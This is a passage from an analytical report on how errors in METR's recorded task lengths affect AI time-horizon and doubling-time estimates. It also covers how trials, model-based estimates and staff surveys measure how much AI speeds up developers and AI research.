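| Geometric mean of four people's times | 17.9 hours | 9.5 to 34 hours |

The correction would be smaller if the task's writers had set out to create day-long tasks. If the true lengths of such tasks centred on eight hours, with the same spread, the estimated task would probably take about 16 hours.

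Overestimated task lengths raise the 50 percent horizons of strong models. A model that solves half of the tasks recorded at 20 hours gets a 20-hour horizon, even if most of those tasks really take about ten hours. The 80 percent horizon tends to be too low, because some tasks recorded at one hour really take five, and a model that fails them looks unreliable on short tasks. These failures make the fitted success curve less steep, so it crosses 80 percent at a shorter length.

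### Two corrections and what they changed

METR estimated the size of these effects in two ways. The simpler was to treat every task recorded at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task, since several of the long tasks probably take at least that long. This lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent and changed the 80 percent horizons less. Some 50 percent horizons stayed above eight hours because those models still solved more than half of the longest tasks. The cap doesn't correct the time for a task that METR recorded at six hours but that really takes two.

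The other correction is simulation extrapolation. METR can't remove the errors from the recorded lengths, so it added more and measured how the horizons changed. It created 200 versions of the data at each of several levels of added noise, recalculated the horizons and fitted a curve to the results. It then extended the curve backwards to estimate the horizons without any errors. The 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon rose by 9 percent.

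These figures are uncertain because they depend on a curve extended beyond the data. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contained, the effect on the 50 percent horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150 percent. Overall, METR guessed that removing the noise for the best models would lower the 50 percent horizon by about 30 percent (possibly anywhere from 0 to 60 percent) and raise the 80 percent horizon by about 20 percent. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on the 50 percent horizon.

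Other choices in the analysis changed the results about as much. The table shows several for Opus 4.6. METR gave some of these results only as percentage changes, which are converted into hours here.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10.5 h | little change |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | over 2 h |
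| The same β for every model | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Noise removed by extrapolation | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 50 min |
| Only private tasks, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the third row, counting failures as successes lowers the 50 percent horizon by a quarter, which looks paradoxical. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should solve almost every very short task. An occasional failure on one flattens the whole fitted curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. When those failures count as successes, the curve can fall more steeply and reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length.

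The drop for private tasks comes mostly from a few public machine learning tasks that Opus 4.5 usually failed and Opus 4.6 usually solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. A handful of tasks can therefore change a horizon by 40 percent, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. All the 50 percent horizons in the table fall inside it, though the last one barely does.

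Some corrections raise the horizon. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but this can underestimate how long a task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.4 hours. Counting the third person as if they had finished at eight hours raises it to 3.6, and their real time would have been longer. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An increase of that size would cancel most of the 36 percent reduction for Opus 4.6 and bring its horizon back to about 10 to 11 hours.

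### The new tasks of November 2026

The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from the suite with longer tasks that METR introduced in November. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimated, and Kinniment and colleagues cover them in the appendix "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". The new suite therefore seems to combine estimated and measured times, as the old one did.

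Under the assumptions of the 20-hour example, a recorded horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a true horizon of about 13 hours if all the task lengths were estimates, and about 24 hours if each were the average of four measured times. The assumed one-hour median is probably too low for a suite with many longer tasks, so the true reduction should be smaller. Still, the level of the trend depends heavily on how many of the new tasks people have actually completed.

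It is also less clear what the length of a very long task means. Cotra points out that one person has to do a typical one-hour task alone, because each step depends on the last, while a team can divide a month's work. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. Few month-long projects are that hard to split. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested using the calendar time that a large team would need. Hardly anyone could afford to measure that for many tasks, so METR would probably have to rely on estimates even more.

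### Does human time measure difficulty?

Even perfectly measured task lengths are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the January suite. METR's standard curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian let the data determine the relationship, and the resulting model better predicted AI success on tasks not used to fit it.

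Longer tasks were clearly harder for AI across the whole suite, but difficulty hardly rose among tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which explains the easy jump from 3 to 30 minutes described earlier. The correction most changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest models.

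Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't need converting into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. This suggests that the rise in the published horizons mostly reflects which tasks the models can solve, while the times humans take mainly supply the unit. Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change on tasks longer than a day.

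In some other fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding videos. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with whether a model could do them.

### Why the doubling time survives

The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every recorded task length is twice the true one, every horizon doubles too, but the ratios and the doubling time stay the same. A percentage error that grows with task length does change the doubling time, because weak models' horizons depend mostly on the lengths of short tasks and strong models' horizons on the lengths of long ones.

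Suppose the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Error in the recorded lengths | Horizon at the start | Horizon after 16 months | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 h | 16 h | 4.0 months |
| Every length is twice the true one | 2 h | 32 h | 4.0 months |
| Overestimated by a further 25% with each doubling of length | 1 h | 39 h | 3.0 months |
| Underestimated by a further 20% with each doubling of length | 1 h | 6.6 h | 5.9 months |

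Over a long period, even an error in the first or last horizon has little effect on the estimated doubling time. Suppose horizons rose from 2 seconds in February 2019 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 14.4 doublings in 84 months, or one every 5.8 months. If the last horizon was really 7 hours 38 minutes, as METR's noise correction suggests, the doubling time becomes 6.1 months.

The same correction matters much more over a short period. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The two horizons imply a doubling time of two months, but correcting only the later one for noise raises the doubling time to four months, so a comparison of two neighbouring models is weak evidence about the trend.

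ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time was stable and the horizons much less so. If all the task lengths were wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the slope would not change. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14 percent.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect than changing their lengths. When METR replaced its suite in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the time estimates of 26. The next table compares the doubling times from the old and new suites. METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.

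| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, January suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run trend stayed the same, but recent progress looked about a fifth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Errors that grow with task length could make AI progress look too slow or too fast. Developers often underestimate large tasks more than small ones, which would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow. For measured times, ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would be too short for a typical professional. This would also make progress look too slow, but nobody outside METR can test it without more data. Leaving out failed attempts would have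 the same effect if people fail long tasks more often. Regression to the mean makes progress look too fast, because METR measured most of the shorter tasks and estimated most of the longer ones.

The earlier example shows roughly how much regression could matter. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months rises tenfold in a year, for example from 2 to 20 hours. If four people had timed each two-hour task but the 20-hour lengths were all estimates, the true rise would be from about 1.95 to 10.5 hours, a doubling every 4.9 months. That is slower than METR's figure but still faster than the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

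The recent acceleration would be entirely an illusion only if the 20-hour tasks were overestimated about 2.8 times as much as the two-hour tasks. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has warned that errors in the lengths of long tasks could have distorted the acceleration seen in 2025, and METR acknowledged this possibility in January.

METR could test this by randomly choosing ten long tasks that have only estimated lengths and paying four people to attempt each one. If the errors are as large as those it found in March, the average ratio of measured to estimated time would be accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to detect a 2.8-fold error. The choice has to be random, and failed attempts have to count, because people are more likely to finish the easier tasks.

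## Predicting how much AI speeds up work

Researchers can time a person who works with AI, but they can't observe how long the same person would have taken without it. A claim that AI makes someone twice as fast therefore relies on an estimate of effort for work that never happened. This estimate can't be checked against an actual figure, so people can repeat the same mistake for years. An experiment can get around this by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI.

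### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the results of such an experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

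Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

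The next table compares what people expected with what happened.

| Who | Expected effect of AI on working time | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 80 |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 62 |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) | 119 |

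If a developer plans 76 minutes for a task and it takes 119, the overrun is 57 percent, well above the 30 to 40 percent typical in surveys of software projects. With an economist's forecast of 61 minutes, the overrun would have been 95 percent.

Although the developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed, they were still fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

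The planning fallacy explains little of this, because the outside experts were even more optimistic than the developers. METR had described the projects to the experts in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy. The experts may have relied on the wrong reference class. In earlier experiments, developers had finished tasks 56 and 21 percent faster with AI, but the tasks were artificial, such as building a very simple web server. Large old projects depend on unwritten knowledge that the AI tools lacked. The developers in METR's study accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and the slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of task they knew best.

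Months of use may not have corrected the developers' own view because each did too few tasks to notice the slowdown. Each completed about eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. If task lengths had a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms, the averages of two groups that small would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 by chance. Even a developer who recorded how long every task took would not be able to detect a 19 percent slowdown. Developers then have to judge by how the work felt, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. After the study, 69 percent kept using Cursor.

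The result applies to early-2025 tools and to 16 people who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned against reading it as evidence that AI slowed down most developers.

### A second use for the estimates

The forecasts that the developers made before the coin flip also helped METR measure the effect. METR fitted this formula to the tasks:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

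The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. A b of 0.17 means that tasks took about 19 percent longer with AI.

Without the forecasts, the slowdown would have looked larger. In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. The developers had expected them to take longer even without AI, so the formula attributes part of the difference to difficulty.

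For this purpose, the forecasts only have to correlate with the real times, and developers have to make them before learning whether they may use AI. The forecasts don't have to be accurate. If every developer had forecast half the real time, the constant a would have absorbed the error. A correlation of about 0.6 removes roughly a third of the random variation, which improves precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks. A company testing a new tool can get this benefit by asking for an estimate of how long each task will take before deciding who uses the tool.

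### Later tools and a spoiled experiment

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say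 how long a single task had taken.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by 60 percent on the other three, which reduces the total by 21.5 percent. If the developer keeps two of those three out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 12 percent. The trial's raw figures are therefore probably too low, and METR believes that AI was speeding up developers by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

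*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The speedup over the whole sample was 6 percent, and it rose to about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to give a high estimate. The missing data could have a larger effect than this, since nobody knows how much time AI saved on the tasks that developers refused to submit.

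### Letting a model estimate the missing time

Another approach is to have a language model estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it, so that nobody has to do the work without AI. METR (2026) tried this on records of 5,305 sessions from January 2026 in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. A researcher then divided this by the staff's active time, counting every ten-minute block in which they typed at least one message. By this estimate, the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI.

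METR treats this as an upper limit. The model's estimates were mostly higher than 34 estimates by people, though typically within a factor of two or three, and nobody compared the model's estimates with measured times. People also use AI for things they would otherwise skip. In one sample of eight code changes, a staff member would not have made about half without AI, and these accounted for 47 percent of the estimated hours. The method counts those hours as saved although nobody would have spent them. The method also leaves out the rest of the working day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

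Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) examined 100,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot, covering all kinds of work. Claude estimated that the tasks would take people about 90 minutes on average without AI and that AI cut this by about 80 percent, which would make people about five times as fast.

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the actual time. The developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.46 for Claude's. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. Showing Claude ten examples with their actual times raised its correlation only to 0.48.

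Claude also tended to overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. Suppose a job takes 8 minutes with AI and 20 by hand, but Claude estimates 40 by hand. The actual time saving is 60 percent, but the calculated saving is 80 percent, so a 2.5-fold speedup looks fivefold.

In another check, Anthropic reworded its question and found that the new estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the old ones. That shows consistency, but a rewording that doubled every estimate would also produce a high correlation. Anthropic also could not see how long people spent checking and fixing Claude's answers after the conversation. When a later Anthropic study accounted for how often Claude failed, its estimate of the productivity gain fell by about half, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

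### Asking the people who use it

AI companies have mostly estimated the speedup by asking their staff. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported productivity gain of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x, as the LessWrong user wunan noted. For the later Mythos model, staff reported about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a gain, if real, would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner, and calls for Anthropic to say more precisely what it is measuring and whether it believes the figure.

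These surveys can also be very small. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models could not yet automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Each answer made up about 6 percent of the result. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

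METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished speed from value, which such surveys often mix up. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful work the person produces with it. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of two days is much faster, but the display may hardly matter. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. Two of the value questions should have gotten nearly the same answer but did not, so wording matters here, as it does in effort estimates.

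The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. METR was able to check the public output of two of the seven people who reported gains of 10x or more, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge could have made their estimates more accurate, or it could have anchored them to its result.

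The 2025 trial could be used to correct the surveys if the error in self-reports were the same for different people, tools and questions. Developers in the trial believed afterward that AI had cut their time to 80 percent of what it would have been without AI, but AI had raised their time to 119 percent, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported by 1.5 gives 2.7x. According to METR, the trial is the only study that has compared self-reports with a measured effect for the same people.

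Counting output avoids self-reports, but output can grow faster than productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that work other than coding can limit the speed of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

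### Anthropic's pace from the outside

In the autumn of 2026, METR measured the progress of a whole company instead of asking individuals about theirs. Its staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. The public evidence for acceleration comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which for this assessment included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

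This method doesn't use estimates of anyone's hours, so optimism about one's own work cannot distort it. It depends instead on the pace in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the 1.4 is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. If Anthropic's earlier pace was about a third faster than measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The index also covers well-specified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on messier work.

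METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody observed. METR had much better evidence for this than a developer has when thinking back over a few weeks, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the guess.

Anthropic had made its own estimate in August. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have thought that Anthropic's estimate was well below 2.

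Many observers had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### What a wrong speedup does to a forecast

Many timeline models take AI's speedup of AI research as an input, because faster research brings every later milestone closer. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace of research. The next table shows the wait for several speedups of researchers' work. The last column assumes progress rises only with the square root of the speedup, as it might if researchers also need computing power for experiments and the supply of computing power doesn't grow any faster.

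| Speedup of researchers' work | Months if progress speeds up equally | Months if progress rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84x (the 2025 trial) | 29 | 26 |
| 1.3x | 18 | 21 |
| 2x | 12 | 17 |
| 4x (the Mythos survey) | 6 | 12 |

A forecaster who uses the staff's 4x when the truth is 2x will expect the milestone five or six months too early. If the speedup grows as the AI improves, both waits and the gap between them are shorter. For example, if the speedup grows 10 percent a month and overall progress speeds up equally, the wait is about 8 months for a starting speedup of 2x and about 5 months for 4x. How researchers' speed affects overall progress is a separate uncertainty, which forecasters ignore when they use a survey's figure directly as the pace of progress in a model.

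### Whether the errors point one way

The methods don't agree even on which way they are likely to be wrong.

| Method | Speed with AI | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | 0.84x | No clear direction, but only 16 people |
| METR trial, from August 2025 | 1.04x and 1.22x | Too low, because developers held back the best tasks for AI |
| METR transcripts, January 2026 | 1.5x to 13x | Too high, because people do extra work with AI |
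| Anthropic conversations, 2025 | 5x | Too high, because it omits checking and fixing |
| METR survey, 2026 | 3x in speed, 1.4x to 2x in value | Probably too high |
| METR assessment of Anthropic, 2026 | 1.9x in test scores | Unknown |

People have probably overestimated how much AI speeds up their own work, but the only careful comparison is from early 2025. Predictions of how much the whole field would accelerate were too low in 2026, at least among the people Mowshowitz mentions. Someone can overrate how much AI helps with today's task and still underrate how quickly the tools will improve. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup after the 2025 trial, and a year later its model's probability for the speedup implied by METR's assessment was too low. A forecaster who always divides self-reports by 1.5 could also underestimate the speedup.

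Randomised trials are still the best replacement for impressions, but they need a new design. METR has suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, having researchers choose the tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't hold back the ones they want AI for, but the tasks may not resemble real work. Assigning each developer to one condition lets those with AI run several agents at once, but people who dislike working without AI may still refuse to take part. A company could instead randomly give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, which fewer people would refuse. Multiplying the gains from one model to the next would give a rough total, but the errors would compound.

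*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes figures that companies could track directly for their research as a whole, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than wages. It still includes staff surveys because they are cheap, and recommends using several measures together. METR advises asking managers or productivity researchers about the value that others produce, which would also avoid having people judge their own work. If companies also saved each survey's forecast for the following year, they could at least check it against what the same people report later, and against the results of any trials.
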